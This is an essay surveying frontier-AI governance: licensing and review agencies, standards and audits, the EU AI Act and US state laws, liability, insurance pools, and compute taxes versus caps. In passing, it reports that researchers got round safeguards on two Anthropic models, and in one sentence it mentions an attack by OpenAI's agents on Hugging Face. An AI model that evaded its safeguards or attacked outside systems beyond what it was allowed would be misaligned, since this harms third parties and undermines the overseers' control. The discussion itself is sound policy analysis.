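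The drug figure is a poor guide to the cost of an AI licence, because most of that money goes on research and clinical trials, including trials of drugs that fail. A developer that spends hundreds of millions of dollars on a training run could afford a review costing a few million. The objection is stronger for a small laboratory that trains a comparable model cheaply, and for a developer that wants to publish its weights and has no sales to pay for a review. Delay may matter more than fees, since a model that waits six months for approval may be out of date.

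Stanford HAI's *The AI Regulatory Alignment Problem* (2023), a shorter version, recommends the group's preferred alternatives, incident reports and outside audits with government oversight. Officials would learn more about the risks without a large new agency. Neither measure would stop a release, so they help most where the first incident is small enough to learn from.

### What has changed since

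Governments now have more experience testing AI models. *America Needs an Off-Ramp Between Doing Nothing and Shutting AI Down* (Rasser, 2026) reports that the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation has carried out more than 40 evaluations. The center has agreements to test models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI before release. An executive order of 2 June 2026 directed agencies to develop a voluntary system for evaluating frontier models up to 30 days before release, and expressly ruled out compulsory licensing.

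Ten days later the government imposed a licence requirement anyway. After researchers at Amazon reportedly found a way round the safeguards on two Anthropic models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, the Commerce Department told Anthropic that it needed a licence to provide them to any foreign person. The company concluded that it could comply only by shutting the models down for everyone. Public access to Fable 5 returned after 18 days. Anthropic said the order had not explained the security concern in detail, and Rasser found no sign of an established procedure for checking the claim. The episode involved a prohibition and a withdrawal, as an approval system can, but no application, agreed evidence or clear way to appeal.

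Rasser concludes that Congress should create a review agency with 30 days to examine a model before release and 72 hours to check an urgent claim about a model already in use. The agency might require a repair for a narrow flaw, restrict access to a model that gives moderate help to criminals, and suspend a model only for an acute threat. The FAA similarly orders repairs to most faulty aircraft and grounds only a few. Mark and Scher think courts would probably uphold approval rules if Congress clearly authorised them, but they worry that ordinary administrative procedure is too slow for AI.

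The new evidence answers part of the critique. An agency can test a model for a specific danger, such as the ability to break into a computer network, without knowing everything else people will do with it. If the model succeeds, officials have a good reason to demand safeguards. If it fails, they learn much less, because no test can prove that a model lacks an ability. Current evaluations are therefore better at justifying a refusal than at certifying that a model is safe, but Salvador's scheme requires that certification.

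The shortage of staff remains serious. The American centre has about 30 employees and has received about $30 million since 2024. Rasser cites an estimate that a properly equipped centre would need about $84 million a year, which is small compared with the cost of a single large training run. Congress could raise the money from fees, as it does for the FDA, but Rasser prefers public funding so that the centre does not depend on the companies it examines.

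With so few staff, the rule for missed deadlines could matter as much as the tests. Rasser would put the burden of proof on the government and let its orders lapse if it missed a deadline. The drug law of 1938 worked similarly. Under such a rule, an overloaded agency would let some models through without properly examining them. If a missed deadline counted as a refusal, as a strict licence would require, the same agency would hold up safe models, and developers would have a strong reason to lobby for more agency staff.

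## Standards, audits and disclosure

Standards set requirements in advance for every company's products or conduct. A company that meets them can usually go ahead without waiting for an official's decision, as it would have to under a licensing system. Someone still has to check whether companies comply, so governments often combine standards with audits and duties to disclose information.

### Three kinds of standard

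The National Academies' *Designing Safety Regulations for High-Hazard Industries* (2018) explains that American pipeline rules include all three main kinds of regulation. The rule on external corrosion is a specification standard. Buried steel pipes corrode from the outside, and engineers have a proven way to prevent it, so the regulator requires operators to run a weak electric current through the steel. Pipes can also burst under too much pressure, and the regulator addresses this with a performance standard. It sets a formula for the maximum safe pressure and lets the operator choose the steel, wall thickness and manufacturing method.

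Diggers and ploughs also damage pipelines, but the risk depends on who lives and works near each stretch of pipe. The regulator therefore requires each operator to write its own programme for preventing this damage. This is a management-based standard, which requires a company to study its own risks and plan how to control them. Regulators can use more than one kind of standard against the same danger. In this case, a specification rule also requires operators to take part in a system that lets builders call before they dig.

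In *Management-Based Regulation*, Coglianese and Lazer (2003) proposed choosing among the three based on whether the regulator can measure the result it cares about at a reasonable cost, and whether the companies are similar enough and their technology stable enough for one method to suit them all.

| | Regulator can measure the result | Regulator cannot measure the result |
|---|---|---|
| Companies are alike and change slowly | Performance or specification standard | Specification standard |
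| Companies differ or change quickly | Performance standard | Management-based standard |

Coglianese and Lazer generally prefer performance standards where the regulator can measure results, because companies can then look for the cheapest way to comply. Management-based standards, which impose a duty to plan, are for cases where officials can neither measure the result nor prescribe a method. The company's engineers know more than the officials do, but without that duty they may not look for a danger if the search would cost the company more than it expects to save.

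American meat inspection moved towards this kind of rule in the 1990s. Inspectors had long examined carcasses by sight and smell, which does not reveal bacteria. A 1996 regulation requires processing plants to chart every stage of production, find the points where they can control contamination, set a limit for each point and record what they do when something exceeds it. Officials do not approve the plan in advance, but they can read the records and take samples. A Massachusetts law requires less. Factories must write a plan for using fewer toxic chemicals and have a state-authorised planner certify it, but they do not have to carry it out.

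Performance standards can fail badly if nobody can tell in time whether a product meets them. *Choices in Regulatory Program Design and Enforcement* (2020) describes how New Zealand replaced detailed building rules with more general goals. Builders tried cheaper materials, but neither they nor the officials had enough experience to know whether the materials would keep water out. The materials let water in, and several thousand homes and apartment buildings were at risk of collapse.

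### Why AI rules tend to regulate management

In *Leashes, not guardrails*, Coglianese and Crum (2025) argue that AI meets both conditions for management-based rules, because it changes quickly and has uses ranging from film recommendations to cancer screening, and because an outside regulator often cannot define or monitor its harmful outputs. They compare fixed rules to a road guardrail, which works only if someone knows where the road goes. They prefer rules that work like a leash, which allows some movement but requires a person to hold it.

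A model banned from using race as an input may still discriminate, because it can learn to rely on postcodes and other data that correlate with race. The ban could also stop the developer from finding the problem, since testing for discrimination requires knowing who belongs to which group. A uniform performance test suits only a narrow product, such as an AI braking system, which can undergo the same test as any other brakes.

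Coglianese and Crum also discuss a self-driving test car that killed a woman as she crossed an Arizona road at night in 2018. The software detected her 5.6 seconds before the crash but could not tell whether she was a pedestrian, a cyclist or something else. The human supervisor was allegedly watching television on a phone. Coglianese and Crum suggest that an outside reviewer of the company's safety plan might have asked for more testing at night. Nobody can know whether that would have saved her, but a useful plan would have needed to cover the supervisor's attention as well as the software.

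They argue against fixed rules for AI as a whole, but not against fixed rules for particular dangers with a known remedy. They accept, for example, that a law could make chatbots refer people who ask about self-harm to a crisis line. In a separate article on new technology, Coglianese suggests that regulators could require specific security measures such as multi-factor authentication, which requires more than a password to log in. Similar rules could protect model weights. Regulators can write more such rules as they learn what causes accidents.

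The conditions that justify management-based rules also make them hard to enforce. An inspector who cannot say what a safe model looks like will have trouble telling a good safety plan from one that is merely well written. *Choices in Regulatory Program Design and Enforcement* warns that companies can exploit this by doing the minimum and treating the plan as a formality.

### Whether compulsory planning changes conduct

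The best evidence comes from American factories. In the 1990s, 14 states adopted planning rules for toxic chemicals. Many factories were reducing pollution anyway, so a fall in those states alone would have proved little. To measure the rules' effect, Bennear (2007), in *Are management-based regulations effective?*, followed just over 31,000 factories over time and compared changes at those under a planning rule with changes at the others.

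Factories that had to plan reduced their toxic releases more than factories that did not, and were more likely to cut pollution at its source. *Choices in Regulatory Program Design and Enforcement* puts the difference at 30%, but reports that it disappeared after the rules had been in force for six years. In *Management-Based Strategies for Improving Private Sector Environmental Performance*, Coglianese and Nash describe an earlier version of the study, which found that factories that had to plan cut their releases by nearly 60,000 pounds (about 27 tonnes) more than comparable factories.

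The effect may have later disappeared for at least two reasons. Other factories may have caught up, in which case the rules brought improvements forward by several years and reduced people's exposure to pollution in the meantime. Or the first round of planning may have found the cheap savings, and later rounds may have become paperwork. Several experts at the conference Coglianese and Nash report on thought the largest improvements need heavy investment, which a duty to plan is unlikely to bring about by itself.

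The data also came from the factories, which reported their own releases to a federal register. A factory that used slightly less of a chemical could fall below the reporting threshold and appear to have stopped releasing it. *The Impact of Quasi-Regulatory Mechanisms on Polluting Behavior* notes that closer monitoring can make reported releases go up or down, depending on whether regulators can verify the reports. Some of the 30% may therefore reflect changes in reporting, although Bennear examined whether factories reported fewer chemicals.

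Evidence on similar schemes is mixed. Coglianese and Crum cite research that found less foodborne illness after the change in meat inspection. Coglianese and Nash describe a survey of 3,200 factories. Those whose customers had required them to adopt an environmental management system reported improvements in energy use, recycling and spills, but not in other areas. A project to clean up the Charles River in Boston succeeded partly because it came with more inspections and enforcement.

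This is a reasonable case for compulsory planning where harm accumulates gradually, since a 30% cut in pollution is worthwhile even if it lasts only six years. The case is weaker for AI catastrophes, because a developer could greatly improve its average practice and still overlook the failure that matters most.

### The Boeing 737 MAX

The two 737 MAX crashes show how a detailed safety process can fail when it depends on information from the manufacturer. The aircraft had larger engines than earlier 737s, which tended to push the nose up in some manoeuvres. Boeing added software called MCAS to push the nose down when a sensor indicated it was too high. Each aircraft had two of these sensors, but MCAS relied on one at a time.

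American aviation rules forbid designs in which a single fault could cause a catastrophe. Boeing rated an MCAS malfunction as less than catastrophic because it assumed that pilots would correct the problem within about four seconds, so the rules did not prevent the system from relying on one sensor. But in 2012 a Boeing test pilot in a simulator took more than ten seconds to respond and called the result catastrophic. Boeing later gave MCAS much more power over the aircraft's tail and persuaded the FAA to leave the system out of the pilots' manual. In both 737 MAX crashes, a faulty reading from one sensor made MCAS push the nose down repeatedly while the pilots tried to raise it.

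Congressional investigators found that several of the Boeing employees who checked the company's work for the FAA knew about the simulator test but none told the agency. In a 2016 internal survey, 39% of respondents said they had experienced undue pressure. These employees had the expertise to find the problem but depended on Boeing for their pay and careers.

The FAA could hardly have hired enough engineers to replace company staff. In 2020 Congress kept the system but required the FAA to approve the people who do this work, and introduced penalties for managers who interfere with them. The weakness is relevant to AI because developers also make the first judgement about how dangerous their models are. If they underestimate the danger, the stricter tests and safeguards meant for dangerous models may never apply.

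### What disclosure can add

A duty to disclose requires a company only to reveal information. It can still affect conduct, because customers may go elsewhere, journalists may ask questions and managers may learn something new. *Choices in Regulatory Program Design and Enforcement* reports that American water suppliers committed 30% to 44% fewer violations after they had to notify customers of violations by post. The suppliers also had to meet ordinary water standards, so this is evidence for disclosure as a supplement to other rules.

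In 2019, Daniel Ho and two colleagues used better data to overturn what had been the standard success story for disclosure. The economists Ginger Jin and Phillip Leslie had found that hospital admissions for food-related illness fell by 20% after Los Angeles County began requiring restaurants to display hygiene grades in 1998. But a large salmonella outbreak had struck southern California before the grades began, and illness then also declined in neighbouring counties that had not changed their rules.

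A customer who reads and understands a notice can still do little about a danger to other people. Choosing a safer chatbot does not stop a stranger from using another model to attack a hospital's computers. Reports about frontier models are therefore useful mainly to regulators, researchers, journalists and the developers' own staff. A duty to disclose can also require something engineers cannot yet supply. Guha and colleagues point out that experts disagree about whether anyone can reliably watermark AI-written text, that is, mark it so that software can recognise it later. The EU AI Act requires such marking only as far as it is technically feasible.

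### The European Union's AI Act

The AI Act bans some uses of AI and has separate rules for high-risk uses and general-purpose models. High-risk uses include choosing job applicants, deciding who gets credit and controlling some safety equipment. Before selling a high-risk system, the provider must set up a risk-management process that continues throughout the system's life, check the quality of the system's data, write technical documentation, arrange for human oversight and test the system for accuracy and security.

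The provider then carries out a conformity assessment, a formal check that the system meets these requirements. For most uses on the Act's list, including hiring, the provider does this itself. Some biometric systems, such as those that recognise faces, need an outside assessor unless the provider has fully applied the official technical standards. AI in a product that already needs outside approval, such as many medical devices, goes through the existing procedure. Finally, the provider signs a declaration and puts the CE mark on the product, as toy manufacturers do.

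The Act's general requirements leave a lot to interpretation. For example, it calls for an "appropriate" level of accuracy without giving a figure. European standards organisations are writing harmonised standards to fill in the details, and authorities will presume that a company following them complies with the corresponding parts of the Act. This saves officials from working out the details themselves but gives considerable influence to the companies whose experts sit on the drafting committees.

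The committees missed their original deadline of April 2025. In 2026 the EU postponed the high-risk requirements from August 2026 to 2 December 2027 for the listed uses, and from August 2027 to 2 August 2028 for AI in products that other safety laws cover.

The duties for general-purpose models have applied since August 2025, but developers have until August 2027 to bring older models into compliance. A developer must document how it built and tested a model, give other companies the information they need to use it, publish a summary of the training data and have a policy for respecting copyright. If the Act classes a model as posing a systemic risk, the developer must also test it (including by trying to defeat its safeguards), reduce the risks it finds, protect the model from theft and report serious incidents.

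A voluntary code of practice explains how to meet these duties. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed it in 2025, xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, and Meta refused. Developers that have not signed must still obey the Act and show in some other way that they do. Under the code, outside evaluators should test the riskiest models, with some exceptions, such as when a developer cannot find a qualified evaluator. Since August 2026 the European Commission has been able to demand documents, test models itself and impose fines.

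### State laws and the September 2026 accord

California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 share a basic design, according to Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*. Large developers must publish a framework that explains how they identify and address catastrophic risks, protect model weights and decide on internal use. When they release a new frontier model, they must publish a report on its intended uses, its restrictions and their assessment of its risks. They must also report critical safety incidents to the state.

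| Rules | Time to report a serious incident | Who checks | Maximum fine |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU, high-risk uses | Usually 15 days | Mostly the provider before sale, national authorities afterwards | €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher |
| EU, models with systemic risk | Without undue delay | European Commission | The same |
| California | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | Attorney general, with no routine audit | $1 million per violation |
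| New York | 72 hours | An office in the state's financial regulator, and the attorney general | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations |
| Illinois | 72 hours | Independent auditors and the state | $3 million for later violations |

California and Illinois protect employees who report dangers and require developers to give them an anonymous way to do so. These rules may matter as much as the published documents, since an employee can reveal that a company is ignoring its own framework. A duty to report incidents helps only if the definition of an incident covers the event, and SB 53's definition did not cover the attack by OpenAI's agents on Hugging Face.

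No state law binds every important developer in the world, and Congress had not passed a federal one by early December 2026. In September 2026, President Trump and the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI, Google, Meta and Nvidia signed an accord. AP's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms* (2026) reports that the accord consists largely of voluntary measures, such as having internal and external auditors assess safety, and leaves open the possibility of later regulation. Trump has encouraged what he calls "self-policing". A company can't be fined just for breaking a voluntary promise, but one that lies to customers or investors about its audits could still face an ordinary deception claim.

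The record of voluntary programmes is not encouraging. More than 300 American metal-finishing firms joined one in the late 1990s and reduced their pollution, but Coglianese and Nash report that many of the improvements came before the programme began. The US Environmental Protection Agency later rewarded companies for good environmental management through a scheme called Performance Track. According to a review in Jotwell, the agency could never show that members achieved better environmental results than other companies. The AI accord has one advantage over these schemes because it includes most of the leading American developers.

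### When a standard stops a release

A standard can slow a release because testing takes time, and it can shape a product because engineers design with the test in mind. It stops a release only if the law bars products that fail. The EU's rules for high-risk uses do this by prohibiting the sale of any system that has not passed its conformity assessment. But this requirement is weaker than a licence when the provider carries out the assessment itself, because authorities will discover many mistakes only after the sale.

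The EU lets developers release general-purpose models without prior approval, as soon as they believe they have met their duties. The Commission can later order a developer to restrict, withdraw or recall a model. Such an order works when the model runs only on the developer's own servers, but not once its weights are published.

California's law restrains large developers mainly by requiring them to follow the frameworks they publish. It contains no general ban on releasing a dangerous model, but if a company's framework says that it will not release a model that could help make a biological weapon, the state can seek a fine for releasing one. The company may change the framework, as long as it publishes the new version and its reasons within 30 days. This arrangement rewards vague promises, which are harder to break.

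In June 2025, New York's legislature passed a bill that would have prohibited releasing a frontier model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Before signing the bill, Governor Kathy Hochul negotiated changes that removed this prohibition and brought the law closer to California's.

The fines differ greatly in their likely effect. A company with annual revenue of $10 billion could be fined $300 million in Europe, or 3% of revenue, but at most $1 million per violation in California. Several violations could increase the California total, and bad publicity might cost more than the fine, but a company expecting large profits from a release could treat California's penalty as a minor expense.

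The state laws may still influence releases indirectly. A safety team can point to a published promise when managers want to rush a release, and incident reports can help legislators decide whether to adopt stricter rules. These benefits depend on the company telling the truth, which is the main reason to have outsiders check its disclosures.

### Who chooses the auditor

Independent auditors can supply expertise that governments lack, and they can examine secret material without publishing it. Nat Purser of the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute, which supports mandatory audits for all frontier developers, told AP that oversight becomes harder as models become more powerful. An outside auditor could have asked Boeing for the simulator results, but only if someone knew they existed.

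The Great American AI Act, a bipartisan discussion draft that Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan released in 2026, would create licensed auditors called independent verification organisations. According to the Future of Privacy Forum, a large developer would have to hire one within a year of the law's passage and every six months after that. The auditor would see unredacted documents and judge both whether the developer had followed the rules and whether its safeguards were adequate. Federal officials could order extra audits after a serious incident or a major change to a model.

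Licensing would keep out unqualified auditors, but a developer that hires its own auditor can still choose a lenient one, so auditors may soften their findings to keep a client. Financial auditing has the same problem. After the energy company Enron collapsed, Congress created a board to inspect the auditors of public companies and restricted the other services those auditors could sell to their clients, but the companies still pay for their own audits.

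An experiment in the Indian state of Gujarat tested a stronger remedy. Factories there had to hire private auditors to measure their pollution, and the auditors often reported figures just below the legal limit when the true ones were higher. In a study published in 2013, the economists Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone, Rohini Pande and Nicholas Ryan worked with the state regulator on a trial with 473 factories. For about half of them, the regulator assigned the auditor at random, paid a fixed fee from a central fund and sent other staff to repeat some of the measurements. In the second year it also paid auditors more for accurate reports. Under this system, auditors became about 80% less likely to pass a factory falsely, and the factories reduced their pollution.

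A government could use the same method for AI by collecting fees from developers, assigning licensed auditors itself and having a second team repeat some of the tests. Only a few organisations can test frontier models, so random assignment would offer less protection than it did in Gujarat, especially if the auditors hoped to work for the developers later. Repeating a test would also be less informative than remeasuring a factory's smoke, which shows whether the factory broke the limit. A second team that runs the same test on a model can only confirm the score, and both teams may have missed the ability that makes the model dangerous.

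## Liability, insurance and taxes

Liability and taxes restrain a technology without a permit or a ban. A company that expects to pay for the harm it does has to weigh that harm against its profit, which gives it a reason to prevent the harm even if no official has told it how.

### Negligence and strict liability

Suppose a new system has a 1% chance of causing a $10 billion disaster, and a $50 million precaution would cut that chance to 0.2%. Expected harm would fall from $100 million to $20 million. That $80 million reduction is more than the precaution costs, so the precaution is worth buying.

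*Liability for Accidents* (2008), by the Harvard Law School economist Steven Shavell, compares two legal rules that could lead a company to take a precaution. Suppose the precaution costs $50 million and cuts the expected harm from accidents from $100 million to $20 million. Under strict liability, a company pays for any harm it causes, however careful it was. It therefore minimises *x* + *p*(*x*)*h*, where *x* is its spending on care, *p*(*x*) the chance of an accident at that level of spending, and *h* the harm. This total is $70 million with the precaution and $100 million without it. Under negligence, a company pays only if it took less care than the court considers reasonable. If a court would expect this precaution, the company spends $50 million to avoid an expected bill of $100 million.

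Negligence and strict liability can lead the company to different decisions about whether to launch at all. Under negligence, a company that takes the precaution does not have to pay for the remaining $20 million of expected harm, which falls on the victims. It would therefore launch a system that earns $60 million before paying for the precaution, even though the precaution and the remaining harm together cost $70 million. Strict liability would stop that launch because the company would have to pay for both. Negligence also has little effect on conduct that courts find hard to judge, such as research and development, which is Shavell's example.

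Under strict liability, a court has to establish only the harm and its cause. In a negligence case, it must also decide how much care was worth taking, which is difficult for frontier models because developers have only a few years' experience of testing them. Companies that expect courts to misjudge this may also spend too much on care.

Most accident law is based on negligence. American courts reserve strict liability largely for "abnormally dangerous" activities, which are uncommon and can do great harm even when done carefully. In *Your AI Breaks It?*, Gabriel Weil, a law professor at Touro University, gives the examples of blasting with dynamite and keeping a tiger, and would treat frontier AI in much the same way. Using AI is now too common to qualify, but training frontier models may still be uncommon enough, since only a few companies do it.

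### Choosing between liability and rules in advance

In *Liability for Harm Versus Regulation of Safety* (1983; journal version 1984), Shavell proposed choosing between liability and regulation based on who knows more about the risk, whether the injurer could pay for the harm, whether anyone would sue, and what each system costs to run.

Liability leaves the choice of precautions to the company, so it works best when the company understands the risk better than officials do. An AI developer sees its own training data, failed tests and internal incidents, which favours liability for ordinary faults. But officials may know more about biological weapons or foreign spies, and nobody has a reliable estimate of the chance of a catastrophe.

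The threat of a lawsuit also depends on the company's ability to pay. A large developer could compensate one patient whom its chatbot misled about a dose, but not the victims of a pandemic that its model helped someone start.

Victims may not sue if they cannot tell what hurt them. Courts usually ask whether the defendant more likely than not caused the harm. If a criminal used three companies' models and each is equally likely to have supplied the crucial help, none of the companies would pay, because each has only a one-in-three chance of being responsible. A court could instead charge each of them a third of the damage, as some American courts have done with drugs whose maker the victim could not identify. For injurers who often escape liability, Shavell proposes multiplying damages by 1/*q*, where *q* is the chance that they have to pay. If one victim in five wins, damages should be five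 times the harm, though a company is less likely to be able to pay that much.

Courts spend money on a case only after someone is hurt, while inspectors have to be paid every year. But lawsuits are expensive. Shavell cites estimates that the liability system uses up a dollar or more for every dollar a victim receives, and concludes that if lawsuits did not also deter harm, ordinary insurance would compensate people better. Inspecting a few frontier developers would cost little compared with the damage a serious accident could do.

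Shavell applied these conditions and found that liability suits typical accidents, while serious hazards to health or the environment call for direct regulation. Defamation by a chatbot belongs with the typical accidents, and Dickinson would leave it to the courts. A model that could help someone release a virus fails two of the conditions, because its developer might be unable to pay for the harm and might never be sued.

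A government can also combine liability with safety regulation. Shavell's *A Model of the Optimal Use of Liability and Safety Regulation* (1984) finds that a combination is generally best, because regulators lack information and those who cause harm may escape suit or be unable to pay. A rule can set a minimum level of safety for companies that do not fear lawsuits, while liability gives the others a reason to do more.

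Lawyers disagree about whether liability or regulation should come first for AI. Matthew van der Merwe, Ketan Ramakrishnan and Markus Anderljung argued that tort law should mostly fill gaps until governments introduce proper regulation. Weil (2024), in *Tort Law Should Be the Centerpiece of AI Governance*, replied that liability deals directly with the main problem, the risk that developers impose on others. Liability does this only for harm the developer expects to pay for.

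### The firm that cannot pay

In the example above, the precaution costs $50 million and prevents $80 million in expected harm. A company with $2 billion in assets will still decline it. The company cannot lose more than it owns, so cutting the chance of disaster by 0.8 percentage points saves it only 0.8% of $2 billion, or $16 million, in expected losses.

| Company's assets | Expected payment without the precaution | Expected payment with it | Saving | Does a $50 million precaution pay? |
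|---|---|---|---|---|
| $2 billion | $20 million | $4 million | $16 million | No |
| $6.25 billion | $62.5 million | $12.5 million | $50 million | It breaks even |
| $10 billion or more | $100 million | $20 million | $80 million | Yes |

Lawyers call such a company judgment-proof. *The Judgment Proof Problem* (Shavell, 1986) shows that the problem is milder under negligence than under strict liability, because a careful company escapes liability. In the example, the company would compare the precaution's $50 million price with 1% of its assets, so it would buy the precaution once it owned more than $5 billion, instead of $6.25 billion under strict liability.

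A judgment-proof company also takes on too many risky projects. A company with $2 billion in assets has an expected liability of $20 million for the disaster, so it would launch a system that earns $25 million even though the expected harm is $100 million.

The company also has little reason to buy insurance. A fair premium for full cover would be $100 million, of which $80 million would pay for losses the company would never bear. A legislature could make insurance compulsory. If the insurer can check whether the company took the precaution, it will charge $20 million with the precaution and $100 million without, and the company will pay for the precaution. If the insurer can't check, the premium is the same either way, and the company has even less reason to be careful than it had without insurance, because its own $2 billion is no longer at risk.

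In Shavell's example, a nuclear utility's insurer can easily check whether the utility has installed a safety device, but not how well it trains its operators. Similarly, an AI developer's insurer could probably check who has access to a model's weights, but would have more trouble judging whether the safety team had tried hard to make the model misbehave.

Other remedies have drawbacks too. A law could require a company to own enough assets to pay for the worst accident it might cause, but *Minimum Asset Requirements and Compulsory Liability Insurance* (Shavell, 2005) argues that this can exclude small companies whose work is worth the risk. Courts could hold a parent company liable, which helps if the parent has money and controls what the subsidiary does. Prosecutors could threaten managers with prison, though imprisonment is expensive for society.

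### The nuclear insurance pool

In the United States in the 1950s, insurers would not cover a reactor for more than $60 million, and companies were unwilling to build reactors that might bankrupt them. The Price-Anderson Act of 1957 added $500 million of government cover and limited the industry's liability to the combined private and government cover. Congress later replaced most of the public money with a pool funded by reactor operators.

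An operator now generally buys $500 million of insurance for each large nuclear plant. If an accident costs more, every operator in the country must contribute up to about $166 million for each of its reactors, in yearly instalments. Together the two layers come to about $16 billion. The companies owe nothing beyond that, and Congress would decide what else to do for the victims. After a serious release of radiation, operators must give up most of their legal defences, so victims do not have to prove negligence.

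The pool provides far more money than one operator's insurance could, and it gives each operator a reason to care about the others' safety. American operators inspect one another's plants through an institute they founded after the Three Mile Island accident in 1979. But an operator that causes an accident contributes no more per reactor than any other operator, so the law relies on licensing to keep each plant safe.

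The limit also means that the industry does not pay the full cost of the worst disasters. In 2016 Japan's government estimated the cost of the Fukushima accident at 21.5 trillion yen, then about $190 billion. Even without the work on the wrecked plant, which the American pool would not cover, the cost is several times what the pool holds.

Five AI developers would each have to promise about $3 billion to match the American nuclear pool. They would also have to let competitors examine their safety work, which they have more reason to resist than electricity companies do. A low limit on liability would be worse than no limit, because it would give a rich company as little reason to take precautions as a poor one. If the law capped liability at $2 billion, a developer worth $1 trillion would reduce its expected liability by only $16 million by taking the precaution in the example, so it would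 also decline to take it.

### Punitive damages for near misses

After a large enough catastrophe, there may be nobody left to sue and no court to hear the case. In *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence*, Weil proposes making developers pay for that risk earlier, when a model causes a smaller accident that the company can pay for. The court would add punitive damages for the catastrophe that the same conduct might have caused.

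For example, suppose that releasing a poorly tested model has a 0.1% chance of causing $1 trillion of harm, which is an expected loss of $1 billion. Suppose the same release also has a 5% chance of causing a smaller accident, such as shutting down a hospital's computers. For the company's expected payment to equal the expected loss from the catastrophe, punitive damages for the smaller accident would have to be $1 billion divided by 0.05, or $20 billion. This works only if the company has $20 billion to pay.

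The proposal therefore works only if defendants are insured or very rich. At Harvard College (2026), Weil presented it as part of a framework with strict liability and compulsory insurance that increases with a model's dangerous capabilities. American law would have to change to allow this, because some states forbid insurance against punitive damages, and in 2003 the Supreme Court indicated that such damages should rarely reach ten times the victim's compensation.

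The court would also have to estimate the chance of a catastrophe that has never happened. *Corrective Taxation versus Liability* (Shavell, 2011) points out that under ordinary liability, injurers pay for the harm that occurs, so the state does not have to work out the expected harm. Weil's version gives up much of this advantage to cover harm that ordinary damages cannot.

Developers might also prevent small accidents without reducing the catastrophic risk, for instance by keeping a model out of hospitals instead of making it safer. In a discussion of *Tort Law Can Play an Important Role in Mitigating AI Risk*, Weil acknowledges this problem and replies that damages should depend heavily on how strongly the small harm correlates with the catastrophic risk. A failure of the model's basic safeguards would then lead to much higher damages than a mistake in one product. The proposal works best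 where small accidents are much more common than catastrophes and have the same cause. It does not cover near misses that injure nobody, because nobody can sue over them.

### A tax or a cap on compute

A tax equal to expected harm, due whether or not an accident happens, avoids the problem of firms that could not pay for the harm they cause. The company with $2 billion could easily afford a tax of $100 million, or $20 million if it took the precaution. But officials would have to estimate the risk to set the tax.

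Officials would also have to choose between a tax and a direct limit. In 1974 the economist Martin Weitzman compared the two in *Prices vs. Quantities*. Either could achieve the same result if officials knew all the costs and benefits, but the choice matters because they don't. A tax fixes the price and leaves the amount of the activity uncertain, while a limit fixes the amount and leaves its cost uncertain.

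Weitzman uses an emergency rescue that needs a certain number of aircraft to show when setting a quantity is better than setting a price. If an official offered a price per flight, too few pilots might turn up, with disastrous results, so it is safer to order the number required.

The advantage of prices over quantities is approximately

Δ = *σ*²(*C″* + *B″*) / 2*C″*²

For AI, the quantity is the amount of compute that developers agree not to use. *C″* measures how quickly the marginal cost of restraint rises, *B″* (a negative number) measures how quickly its marginal benefit falls, and *σ*² measures how uncertain officials are about the marginal cost. A tax is better if the marginal cost rises faster than the marginal benefit falls, and a cap is better if it rises more slowly.

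Suppose each unit of training compute does $10 million of expected harm, and officials expect developers to use 100 units if each unit is taxed at $10 million. Officials could instead cap use at 100 units. Under the tax, developers might use 150 units if compute proves more valuable than expected, or 50 if it proves less valuable. Both amounts are correct, because developers buy only the units that are worth more than the harm. Under the cap, they would use 100 units in either case. If the value of a unit turns out to be $5 million higher or lower than expected, and falls by $100,000 with each additional unit used, the formula gives the tax an average advantage of $125 million over the cap.

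The result reverses if a disaster costing $2 billion occurs at some point between 110 and 140 units. Under the tax, developers pass that point half the time, so the average loss is $1 billion. The cap prevents the disaster at an average cost of $125 million.

That argument requires officials to know roughly where the danger begins. If the disaster is equally likely to start anywhere between 0 and 1,000 units, each extra unit adds 0.1% of $2 billion, or $2 million, to the expected harm. A tax of $12 million a unit would cover this, and would again be better than a cap. Steep harm past some point is therefore a weaker reason for a cap when officials have no idea where that point is.

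Two other features of AI still favour a cap. Weitzman found that caps do better than taxes when the cost and the benefit of restraint rise together. Compute may prove unexpectedly valuable because it produces unexpectedly capable models, which may also be more dangerous. A tax would then allow the most training when restraint mattered most. Taxes work better when many independent producers have different costs, because the producers who can cut back most cheaply do most of the cutting. This advantage is smaller in frontier AI, which has few developers using similar methods.

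A government could tax compute up to a limit and forbid any use above it until it had better evidence. This would suit an irreversible danger when officials know only roughly where it begins. They would need to revise both the tax and the limit regularly as algorithms improve.

*Prices versus Quantities across Jurisdictions* (Weitzman, 2019) extends the test to several governments that each regulate pollution affecting the others. If their uncertainties are independent, each does best by applying the original test to its own costs and benefits. A country that ignores harm abroad might therefore choose a tax where a worldwide authority would choose a cap.

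### AI liability law in 2026

Congress has not passed a general law on liability for AI, so victims in the United States rely mainly on state law. *Tort Law Can Play an Important Role in Mitigating AI Risk* identifies the need to prove negligence and the tight limits on punitive damages as the two main gaps. Victims can also bring product liability claims. In May 2025 a federal judge in Florida let a mother pursue such claims against the chatbot company Character.AI over her son's suicide, but the parties later settled, so the case produced no ruling on appeal.

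Since January 2026, a California statute has barred defendants from avoiding liability by arguing that an AI system acted autonomously. Another California law, SB 53, gives injured people no new claim for damages. In Congress, a 2025 bill from Senators Dick Durbin and Josh Hawley would treat AI systems as products, and the draft SAFE AI Act would make developers liable for their models' unintended actions against third parties.

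The European Union proposed special liability rules for AI but later withdrew them. In September 2022 the European Commission proposed a directive that would have let courts presume, unless the defendant showed otherwise, that an AI system had caused the damage. According to the European Parliament's *AI liability directive*, courts could also have ordered companies to disclose evidence about high-risk systems. In February 2025 the Commission said it would probably withdraw the proposal because it saw "no foreseeable agreement" among member states. Verfassungsblog's *Anatomy of a Fall* (2025) notes that the announcement followed American criticism of European regulation at a summit in Paris, but the proposal was already in trouble. A parliamentary committee called it premature and unnecessary, and the Commission formally withdrew it in October 2025.

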